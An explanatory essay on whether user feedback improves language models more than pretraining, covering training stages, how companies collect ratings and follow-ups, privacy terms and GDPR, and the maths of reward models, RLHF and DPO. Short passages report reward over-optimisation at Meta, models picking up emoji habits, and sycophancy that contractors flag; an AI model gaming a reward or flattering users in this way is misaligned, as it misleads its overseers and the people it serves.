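# Are user interactions worth more than pretrained knowledge for improving AI models?

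## What a model learns from text and what it learns from people

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train a model first on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and then on far smaller collections of examples, judgements and scored attempts. Some of the judgements come from users. A programmer who rejects a suggested edit, or a student who tells a chatbot that its sum is wrong, leaves a record that the company can train on.

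Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that high-quality data is running out, and they propose conversations with users as a new source of improvement. A stronger claim is that users' decisions, corrections and ratings already improve models more than additional raw data does. Testing that claim requires knowing what each source supplies and in what sense one could be worth more.

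### The stages of training

A new model is a network of connections whose strengths, called weights, start as random numbers. In pretraining, a program feeds the model a passage, has it predict the next token, and then adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would have given the actual next token a higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Pretraining lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token in position t. Each term is zero when the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1, and grows as that probability shrinks.

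*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) lists the usual sources of pretraining data as Common Crawl (a non-profit's archive of billions of web pages), open code repositories, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Most companies keep the exact mix private, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything about its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. On a cluster of 1,024 processors, the larger model took about 47 days to finish its text training and about 9 more for the first round of the training that followed. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens.

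Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If asked to write a sorting function, it may continue with four more exercises, as if the request came from a homework sheet. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later training, calls this "knowledge without behavior". Many developers now add a stage called midtraining before they try to change the model's behaviour. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of billions of tokens of software records for this stage, along with a small share of recordings of AI agents at work.

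The rest of training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, people or other models pick the better of two answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred kind, often using a reward model that predicts these choices. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and receives only a score for each. As *Controllable AI* (2026) explains, the score can reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. A score from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward.

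How much ability post-training can add is disputed. *What Broke & Why* says that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding assistant, offers some evidence that post-training can add more than this suggests. During reinforcement learning, the model's average score rose, and so did its best score over several attempts at the same problem. Cursor interprets this as a sign that the model learned to reach correct solutions it had been missing. But the model may already have been able to reach them, so rarely that a limited number of attempts would not show it.

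Post-training also includes much more than learning from users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. By itself, this finding is not evidence about the value of users, because post-training can also draw on feedback from programs that run tests, or on synthetic examples. Ettinger and colleagues taught Olmo 3 to reason partly from such examples.

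### Two meanings of "raw knowledge"

People who say that raw knowledge has lost its value may mean the training text or the abilities stored in the weights after pretraining. The difference matters commercially because a company can own all the text and still have no model. Turning text into weights takes a great deal of computing. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their 56-day run at $2.75 million, for a model much smaller than the leading ones. A company that downloads finished weights gets the abilities without needing the text.

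Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the second meaning an exact form. Let C(T_δ) be the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ on task T, and let C(T_δ | θ) be the length of the shortest one that may also use a model's weights θ. The information that the weights hold about the task is the difference:

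I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long. If the program can use a good model, it may need little more than a prompt or a few training examples. Nobody can compute the shortest possible length, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. The length of the shortest one they found is an upper limit.

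The experiments covered maths, translation and instruction-following, with models of 3 to 32 billion weights. Pretraining made strong scores reachable, but getting the most out of the pretrained weights typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude, and on some tasks 151 kilobytes of added material was enough for a strong score. So most of the information is in place before post-training starts. The small remainder may still be valuable, because a few kilobytes can determine whether anyone can use what the model already contains.

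### One coding conversation, taken apart

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a function that adds up sales by month from a spreadsheet. She runs the function it writes, gets an error, and replies that the function crashes on rows with no date and should skip them. The assistant offers two repaired versions, and she picks the one that also counts the skipped rows. A month later, the function is still in her project.

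| Part of the interaction log | What it supplies | A person's verdict on the model's work? |
|---|---|---|
| Her first request | A realistic prompt | No |
| The assistant's code and the error message | Text from machines | No |
| Her complaint about missing dates | A correction | Yes |
| Her pick between two versions | A preference pair | Yes |
| The function is still there a month later | An outcome | Yes, by inference |
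| The function passes the project's tests | A verifiable reward | No |

The request reflects the user's choice of what to ask, but she had nothing to judge yet. Requests are useful because they are realistic. Real requests often leave much unsaid, and more than one solution can satisfy them. In a benchmark Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the typical task description was 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, even though the tasks required changing far more code.

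A user's correction shows that an answer was wrong and often adds a fact the model lacked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tried to measure how much that added information helps. They took complaints from real conversations and excluded those that applied to only one person, such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. This left 47.9% of the feedback. They then had a large model and a small model revise each faulty answer with and without the complaint. Including the complaint raised the large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

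Another model judged those revisions, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human checker, so the exact figures are uncertain. Agreement was strong in a second test, where the researchers planted the errors. In that test, the large model rose from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small one from 42.7% to 77.9%. In both tests, the stronger model had less to gain from the user. Neither test involved training a model on the corrections, so the results show that the information is there but not that training can extract it.

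The developer's choice between two versions shows which answer she preferred, but not why. The outcome is even less direct evidence of her preference. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor tracks whether an edit persists in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Persistence is an attractive signal because it takes no extra effort from the user, but people also keep code they never read.

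Most user messages in a log don't evaluate the model's response. *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out that a follow-up may simply move the task along. Jin and colleagues had a model sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. First requests made up 27% and new requests 40%, so about two thirds of the messages were just prompts. Another 27% were retries with some feedback, 5% repeated the prompt without feedback, and 1% expressed praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, however, retries with feedback made up 83% of users' messages.

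Logs can also serve as plain training text. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained its Grok 4.5 model alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The newsletter handyai reports in *Model Drop* that the training data included trillions of tokens of developers' interactions. At that volume, most of the data is presumably code and machine output, with few human judgments. Text that no AI product had to collect can also contain human decisions. The software records in the midtraining of Singhal and colleagues, for example, include pull requests, in which programmers propose changes for others to accept or refuse.

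### Users and paid annotators

According to Jin and colleagues, post-training still depends mainly on data from annotators and experts. An annotator typically compares answers to an isolated prompt that somebody else chose and then moves on, while a user has her own task and finds out whether the answer worked. User feedback also grows with use of the product, whereas annotation grows with the labelling budget.

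A company can hire specialist annotators, direct them to a known weakness in the model and have two of them check the same answer. User logs are much rougher data. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) split each conversation into triples of the history so far, the model's answer and the user's next message, and they note that this data has no labels, comparisons or rewards. The developer has to infer from the user's message whether the answer was good. A result obtained with paid annotators therefore cannot simply be treated as evidence about users, even when both kinds of data are called human feedback.

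### Three senses of "more valuable"

To distinguish the senses, suppose a model's score on a test depends on whether its developer used pretraining, user interactions or both.

| | No interactions | With interactions |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0 | 5 |
| With pretraining | 40 | 70 |

Total contribution concerns how much of the final 70 each source deserves credit for. The answer depends on the order in which one adds them. If pretraining comes first, it adds 40 and interactions then add 30. If interactions come first, they add 5 and pretraining then adds 65. A common way out, which economists call the Shapley value, is to average over the orders:

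- Interactions: (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5
- Pretraining: (40 + 65) / 2 = 52.5

The two figures add up to 70. Alone, the sources would score 40 and 5, which add up to 45, so the other 25 points exist only because the developer used both. Averaging splits those 25 points evenly, but this is one convention for sharing credit, and another would give different figures.

Marginal contribution is the improvement from adding one source to everything else already in use. For a developer who has a pretrained model and no interactions, adding interactions contributes 30 points. Most large companies already have both, so the useful comparison for them is between a bit more of each. Suppose another month of interactions would raise the score from 70 to 73, and another trillion tokens of text would raise it to 71. Interactions would then be worth more at the margin, even though pretraining still gets three quarters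 of the total credit.

Price depends on what the buyer and her competitors can get elsewhere. Suppose a developer and all her competitors can download the base model free, so they all start at 40 points. Nobody can charge her for the pretraining, however much credit it deserves. User interactions would raise her model to 70, so she might pay up to what the extra 30 points are worth to her business. If a second seller offers equally good logs, the price will fall towards the cost of collecting them, even though they still add 30 points. Substitutes also lower the price. If paid annotators could bring the base model to 65, the logs would be worth only the last 5 points plus whatever she saves on annotators.

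Cursor was close to this developer's position in early 2026. For Composer 2 it took Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for download, and paid for the computing to pretrain it further, mostly on code. Cursor had tested the value of this step by giving a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The better the model predicted code before reinforcement learning, the higher the reward it later earned. The reinforcement learning ran in simulated coding sessions with no live users, so the result applies to user feedback only by analogy. It does suggest that a developer with a free base model may still want more pretraining. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of the company, and Cursor (2026) described access to SpaceX's computing power as a way to build stronger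 models.

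## How companies collect feedback from users

Many people use a chatbot without ever rating an answer, so developers combine a small number of deliberate judgements with a larger number of inferences from users' behaviour. Each kind of feedback introduces its own errors, and people's privacy settings affect whose reactions end up in the data.

### Ratings, comments and side-by-side choices

When a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, the company receives the rating and the conversation that led to the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic explain on their help pages what happens to rated chats, but not how often users click. Users who click are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied with their answers, and 1% of them click thumbs-up, while 9% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The company then receives nine clicks of each kind, and its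 model appears to satisfy only half its users.

Suppose a new version gives 950 good answers. On average it would receive 9.5 thumbs-up and 4.5 thumbs-down, for an approval of 68%. The ratings would rank the two versions correctly but badly understate the quality of both. Even the ranking depends on people's clicking habits staying the same. A redesign that makes the buttons easier to find could move the score without any change in the answers.

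Some products let users add a comment to a thumbs-down. Unlike a click, a comment can explain what went wrong. Writing one also takes more effort, so comments probably come from the most annoyed users. These users can be mistaken. For example, a student who reports a wrong sum may have made the error himself. If the company trains on his complaint without checking it, the model may learn his mistake.

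With a side-by-side choice, the product displays two answers to the same request and the user picks one. The company gets a preference pair without hiring anyone. Because the same person sees both answers, it matters less whether she is generous or hard to please. It does matter whether she reads them. If a share r of users click at random to get on with their work, and careful readers prefer answer A with probability p, then A's share of the clicks will be:

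r/2 + (1 − r)p

If 40% of clicks are random and 80% of the rest go to answer A, A gets 68% of all clicks. Random clicking shrinks A's lead, but with enough clicks the company can detect even a small lead. Errors that all point the same way are worse, because more data does not remove them. The company can shuffle the order of the answers if people favour whichever comes first, but shuffling will not help if they favour the longer one.

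OpenAI built CoVal to capture the reasons behind people's preferences, which a choice between answers doesn't reveal. In this dataset, survey participants wrote and rated criteria for judging answers to particular prompts. The full version includes criteria that conflict with one another, while a condensed version keeps four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. However, a user in the middle of a task has much less patience for explaining a choice than someone answering a survey.

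### Retries and follow-up messages

Many chatbots have a button that produces a new answer to the same request. The company can record both answers and see which one the user continued from. Pressing the button often means that the first answer was bad, but someone looking for a cat's name may press it repeatedly just to see more names. Jin and colleagues counted the times WildChat users repeated a request without adding any feedback, which gives a rough idea of how often people retry without explaining why.

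Follow-up messages are a richer source of feedback, but they skew negative. Praise was rare in WildChat compared with complaints. This does not mean that most answers failed, because satisfied users usually go on to their next task or close the window without saying so. A company that wants to learn from successes has to count some of these silences as approval, though some will come from people who gave up.

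Sorting the messages also introduces errors. There are too many for people to read, so developers have another model classify them, and some are ambiguous. A request to make something shorter, for example, could be a complaint about a rambling answer or a new request. Developers also have to set aside personal complaints, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did, or they will train one user's tastes into a model that everyone uses.

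### What happens to the answer afterwards

When a user edits a model's draft, the company can collect both the original and the version the user preferred. This is another preference pair, and unlike a side-by-side choice, it includes an answer the model did not write. But people also edit because they have changed their minds, or to add facts that weren't available to the model. And the company can't see edits made outside its product, such as when someone copies an email out of a chatbot and rewrites it in a word processor.

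Coding tools can better track what happens to their output, because programmers often work inside them. Cursor's tool, for example, records whether a programmer accepts a suggestion and whether the code is still there later. Accepting takes a second and may follow only a glance. Code that survives for a month has probably run many times, so survival is better evidence that it works, although people also delete good code when plans change. But by the time the outcome is clear, the company may have replaced the model that wrote the code.

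Return visits are the least direct signal. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the dates and times of access, the features people use, the actions they take and when they submit feedback. Meta is among the companies that use behavioural signals. A user who comes back the next day presumably found the product useful, but if she received thirty answers on the first day, her return does not show which were good. She may also have come back out of habit or because her employer pays for the product. Return visits are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a product over many users than for labelling single answers.

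### One conversation on its way to a training set

Suppose a tenant in Dublin who pays for ChatGPT Plus asks it for a letter to his landlord about mould. He gives his name, his address and the landlord's phone number, and mentions that his daughter has asthma. The first draft is too aggressive, so he clicks thumbs-down, asks for something friendlier, and uses the second draft.

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, so OpenAI may train on a user's conversations unless the user turns it off. When a user rates two drafts of a reply, OpenAI stores the user's messages, both drafts and the rating. Archiving a chat removes it from the user's main list, but OpenAI may still train on it.

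Before training on conversations, OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in them. One of its tools for such work is Privacy Filter, a small model that labels each piece of text as private or not. OpenAI released one version for anyone to download and uses a fine-tuned version internally. The released version is designed to detect eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It would probably mask the tenant's name and address and the landlord's number. The daughter's asthma fits none of these categories, so it would probably stay.

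On a public benchmark, the filter found 98% of the private details, and 94% of what it masked was private. If a chat contains ten personal details and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and has more trouble when there is little context, especially in short texts. The internal version may do better on real chats, but outsiders cannot check. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders have very little idea what data companies remove before training.

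The company then has to choose which conversations to use. A random sample reflects what people ordinarily ask. A sample of thumbs-down chats contains more failures to learn from, but training a model only on those would give it a distorted picture of its users. Next, the company labels the conversations it has chosen. A program could record the thumbs-down as a negative rating of the first draft, while a classifier could mark the request for something friendlier as a complaint. A paid reviewer could also read the whole exchange and score it.

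OpenAI does not publish this part of its process in detail, but it could use the tenant's conversation for training in several ways. It could turn the two drafts into a preference pair, with the friendlier one marked as better. That comparison would be slightly misleading, since he had not yet asked for friendliness when the model wrote the first draft. The company could also discard both drafts and keep his request as a realistic prompt for later versions of the model to attempt. Deleting the chat would not necessarily take it out of training, because OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from the user's account.

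### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and critique the replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). The evidence included leaked internal documents and real prompts.

The reviewers mostly scored style and tone. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on the 404 Media report, they checked whether the reply answered the prompt and looked for "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy. Under the guidelines, the chatbot also could not pose as a person. It could say it had found some information, but not that it had a chef's tastes or knew what an experience felt like. Reviewers flagged obvious factual mistakes but did not otherwise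 check accuracy. Separate teams handled threats of harm or self-harm.

The pay was more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and told 404 Media that the rules kept changing and often contradicted one another. Changing rules can also make the data inconsistent. If the rules for sycophancy change in March, identical replies from February and April can receive different scores, and a model trained on both would learn from the difference between two versions of the rules.

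Even hundreds of reviewers can read only a tiny share of users' conversations. If 500 reviewers each read ten conversations an hour for 40 hours a week, they would read 200,000 a week, at a cost of about $1 million. If ChatGPT's 900 million users each had just one conversation a week, the reviewers would read one in 4,500. A company with this many users has good reason to use human scores to train or check an automatic grader, which can then score the rest.

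Cox presents Project Lily as a correction to the belief that models improve only through scraped text, talented engineers and more powerful models. The project is good evidence that OpenAI still considers human judgement worth paying for. It is weaker evidence for the value of users' own judgements, because a contractor judges how well the model responds to the user's situation. The contractor does not know what happened afterwards, for example whether a letter persuaded the user's landlord. But she may notice sycophancy that the user liked, because the flattery is not aimed at her.

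Reviewers did not see usernames, but they could see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. The summary sometimes indicated what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live. This helps a reviewer judge whether a reply suits the person who asked, but it also makes that person easier to recognise, even if the filter has removed every name.

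Users often know little about what ChatGPT has remembered. Zafar, Zannettou and colleagues examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. There has also been a fuller summary since April 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. In *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, Schneier (2025) passes on a prompt that makes ChatGPT print this summary, with headings such as "Helpful User Insights" and "User Interaction Metadata". The Lily reviewers may have seen something shorter than this summary.

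OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach the reviewers, and acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. The benchmark score for Privacy Filter does not measure how often this happened, because the benchmark does not consist of the chats that reviewers read. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page.

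As of early December 2026, OpenAI's help centre says that authorised staff and service providers may access users' content. One listed reason is to improve model performance, unless the user has opted out. The help centre also says that OpenAI may send portions of content to service providers for data annotation, and asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. Users would have to go looking for this information. In September, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The outcome may depend on whether a help page is enough notice.

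Other companies use human reviewers too. Anthropic told 404 Media that its reviewers see chats from users who have switched on the training setting, after account identifiers are removed. Google tells users in the Gemini app that people review some saved chats.

### What the companies' terms allow

OpenAI and Anthropic let people with personal accounts keep their chats out of training, with exceptions. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* contain the terms for rated chats.

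| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats on personal accounts | May train models unless the user opts out | May train models if the user allows it |
| Rated chats | The entire conversation may train models, even after an opt-out | Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Other exceptions | Sessions in Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue; a separate setting for Codex environments | Chats flagged for safety review, which may train models for the safety team |
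| Temporary or incognito chats | Not for training; OpenAI may keep them for 30 days for safety | Not for improving Claude |
| Business customers | Excluded by default, but can opt in | Separate terms, under which the customer controls the data |

Anthropic seems to come closer to asking users before it trains on their chats, but when it introduced the choice in August 2025, the pop-up for existing users had the switch already on. For those who accepted, Anthropic extended storage from 30 days to five years. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company automatically separates chats from the user's ID and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data.

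Someone who has opted out of training at OpenAI and then clicks thumbs-down on one answer may give the company permission to train on the whole conversation, including parts unrelated to the complaint. Explicit and implicit feedback therefore come from different groups of people, since users who have opted out still appear in the ratings but not in the ordinary logs. Opting out covers only new conversations, so OpenAI can keep using earlier ones.

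OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a separate setting called "Include environments", which controls whether OpenAI may train on additional context from the user's coding environment. Opting out of training on chats does not change this setting. The additional context could be valuable because a request to fix a bug is hard to understand without the code that contains it. OpenAI may also use sessions from Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, to improve its models even when the general setting is off. It gives protection against cyber misuse as the reason.

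ABC News reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all store conversations for varying periods and use them for training, and that users can delete chats or turn some of these features off. Under Google's 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, Google could keep chats that human reviewers had read for up to three years, even after the user deleted them. It stored these chats separately from the user's account. Google promised business customers of Workspace, its office software, that it would not train general models on their content without permission.

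In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI on European adults' public social media posts and their conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. It offered them a form to object and said it would not use their private messages with friends and family.

Of these terms, the exclusion of business customers may matter most for judging what user data is worth. Lawyers revising contracts and engineers repairing payment systems can give unusually expert corrections, but they are likely to be working in accounts that the developer does not train on by default. The logs a company can freely use will contain more homework, recipes and personal advice. OpenAI invites customers of its API, the service through which other software uses its models, to share feedback, evaluation data, or inputs and outputs. Some companies offer discounts in return for such data, which suggests that they cannot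 get enough of it for free.

### The European duty to inform users

Article 13 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company that collects personal data from people to tell them, at the time of collection, what it will use the data for and which recipients, or categories of recipients, will get it. Regulators expect any categories to be as specific as possible, for example by indicating the recipients' activity and sector.

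In the EU, a company may have to tell users that contractors will receive their data, even if the contractors see no usernames. The Court of Justice ruled on a similar case in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing EU banks, had collected comments from people who lost money in the collapse of Banco Popular. It passed pseudonymised comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the people who wrote them (eucrim, *Case C-413/23 P*). According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that the duty to identify recipients depends on the collector's position at the time of collection, regardless of whether Deloitte could work out who had written a comment.

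The Court also held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. The same reasoning probably covers much written user feedback, since a complaint about an answer is an opinion. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but PayTechLaw's *Milestone in Data Protection* argues that the ruling applies to the GDPR too because the two laws are closely aligned.

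Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily and concludes that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their conversations. That seems right, but the ruling does not forbid human review or specify how much detail is enough. The vendors listed in OpenAI's European policy include hosting companies, customer service vendors and web analytics services, but not people who read and score chats. OpenAI could reply that the list only gives examples and that its help pages provide the missing information. A regulator could reasonably answer that few users would expect any of those categories to include a contractor reading their conversation.

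European law also affects how much data companies can collect. OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for training, so it does not have to ask for consent first, but users have a right to object. Regulators are stricter about private messages. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the whole EU, announced that several of them had planned to train on messages that their AI agents could reach through users' email and messaging accounts. It called such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, and said that the companies had committed not to go ahead (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, 2026). It was concerned partly about the people who exchange messages with these users, who may not know that an agent is involved and have no setting for opting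 out.

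## How feedback changes a model

A stored conversation affects a model only after a training program uses it to update the model's weights. Some training methods require the user to choose between two answers, while others can use a click, a complaint or the user's next message.

### Learning from preference pairs

Suppose the tenant in Dublin had seen his two letters side by side and picked the friendlier one. Preference training would let the company's model learn from both letters, whereas training it to imitate the friendlier one would make no use of the other. Preference training usually starts with a reward model, which is trained to take a prompt and an answer and produce a score.

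To learn scores from choices, the developer needs a rule that connects the two. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If the reward model scores the friendly letter 1.2 and the aggressive one 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that the tenant picks the friendly letter is 73%.

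The loss for this pair is −log of the probability the reward model gave to his choice. He picked the friendly letter, so the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If he had picked the aggressive one, it would have been 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, and choices it gave a low probability cause larger adjustments. Picking the friendly letter pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27, while picking the aggressive one would have pushed them together with a strength of 0.73.

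*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a theory of choice that economists have also used to study how people travel around cities. In this theory, a person perceives the value of each option with some random error and picks whichever seems better. If the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The theory also assumes that the underlying preferences are consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

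Only the difference between two answers' scores affects the predicted choice, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a more general proof that two reward functions predict the same choices if the gap between them depends only on the prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore means little by itself, and the developer can't safely compare it with the score of an answer to a different prompt.

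### Steering reinforcement learning with the scores

The finished reward model can score answers that no user has seen. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the better ones more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 would get −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The program then raises the probability of every token in the last answer and lowers the probability of every token in the first. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, estimates the value of each token with an additional model, which uses more memory.

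Users are no longer needed at this point, because a reward model trained on a few thousand of their choices can score millions of answers. But its mistakes affect those scores too. If users happened to pick letters with more exclamation marks, reinforcement learning could fill every letter with them.

Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting point. Instead of the plain score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x, the training program maximises the average of:

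r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current model writes the answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training, and β controls how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from that copy. Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and is now twenty times as likely as it was under the frozen copy. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, which leaves 1.7. The average log ratio over the model's own answers is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

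The main reason for the penalty is that the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, usually ones much like those the starting model writes, so its scores for very different answers may be meaningless. The penalty also preserves some variety, since a model trained only to maximize the score could end up writing the same kind of answer every time.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports a case of too much optimisation at Meta, where the team trained the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model scored one version above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from users but only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers, and the new version did not make live users more engaged. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

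Some unwanted habits come from the prompts rather than the reward model. When the same team removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was imitating earlier turns of the conversations in its prompts. Developers therefore have to clean the prompts as well as correct the scoring.

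### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is expensive and can be unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both steps by using a mathematical property of the penalised objective. For any reward function, the best possible model is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the tenant's two letters are the only possible answers and start out equally likely. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2 and β = 1, the best model would write the friendly letter 73% of the time. That would rise to 88% with β = 0.5 and to almost 100% with β = 0.1.

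In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference between their rewards:

r_A − r_B = β log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)]

The right-hand side contains only the probabilities that the current model and its frozen copy assign to the two answers. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model directly, so the model also serves as its reward model.

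Before training, the current model and the frozen copy are identical, so the difference is 0, the predicted chance of the user's choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the friendly letter twice as likely and the aggressive one half as likely. With β = 0.5, the difference is 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.69. The predicted chance rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order cause the largest adjustments.

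DPO needs only stored pairs of answers, which suits a company with a large archive of side-by-side choices, but the pairs may come from an old model whose mistakes the current one no longer makes. The loss also depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, if the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. Nie and colleagues used DPO as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems and relied on reinforcement learning for the main improvement in engagement. In online DPO, the current model writes new answers and a reward model sorts them into pairs. This avoids stale data but requires a reward model, which standard DPO does not need.

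### Predicting how users will react

Few users compare two answers, but nearly all of them do something after reading one. A company can train a classifier to predict that reaction. For each answer in its logs, it records s = 1 if the reaction occurred and s = 0 if it did not. The classifier gives the reaction a probability p, and the loss is:

−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. If the first classifier predicts an 80% chance that the user will continue, the loss is 0.22 when she does and 1.61 when she leaves.

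A missing copy (s = 0) doesn't necessarily mean that the user disliked the answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the probability of a copy as the probability that the user likes the answer times the probability that she copies an answer she likes. Suppose users like 60% of coding answers and copy half of those they like. They like 90% of answers about personal problems but copy only 5% of those. The copying rates are 30% and 4.5%, so a classifier that counts every missing copy as dislike would rank coding answers far higher, even though users like them less often. Dividing each copying rate by the share of liked answers that users copy would recover the 60% and the 90%. But the company has to estimate that share, because it cannot see who liked an answer but didn't copy it.

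Follow-up messages give more detail than a yes or no. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on these messages without preference pairs. They used another model to sort the follow-ups in WildChat into five levels: rejection, correction, neutral, positive engagement (such as a relevant further question) and explicit satisfaction. They excluded most of the neutral messages and numbered the other levels from 1 to 4, which left 186,000 examples.

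How much feedback a log contains depends on how feedback is defined. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, Peng and colleagues classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. An earlier count by Jin and colleagues implies that about 36% of WildChat follow-ups were retries with feedback. Jin and colleagues included clarifications and refined requests, which probably explains much of the difference.

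The WildReward model predicts whether a reaction will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. It then adds the three probabilities to 1:

R(x) = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)
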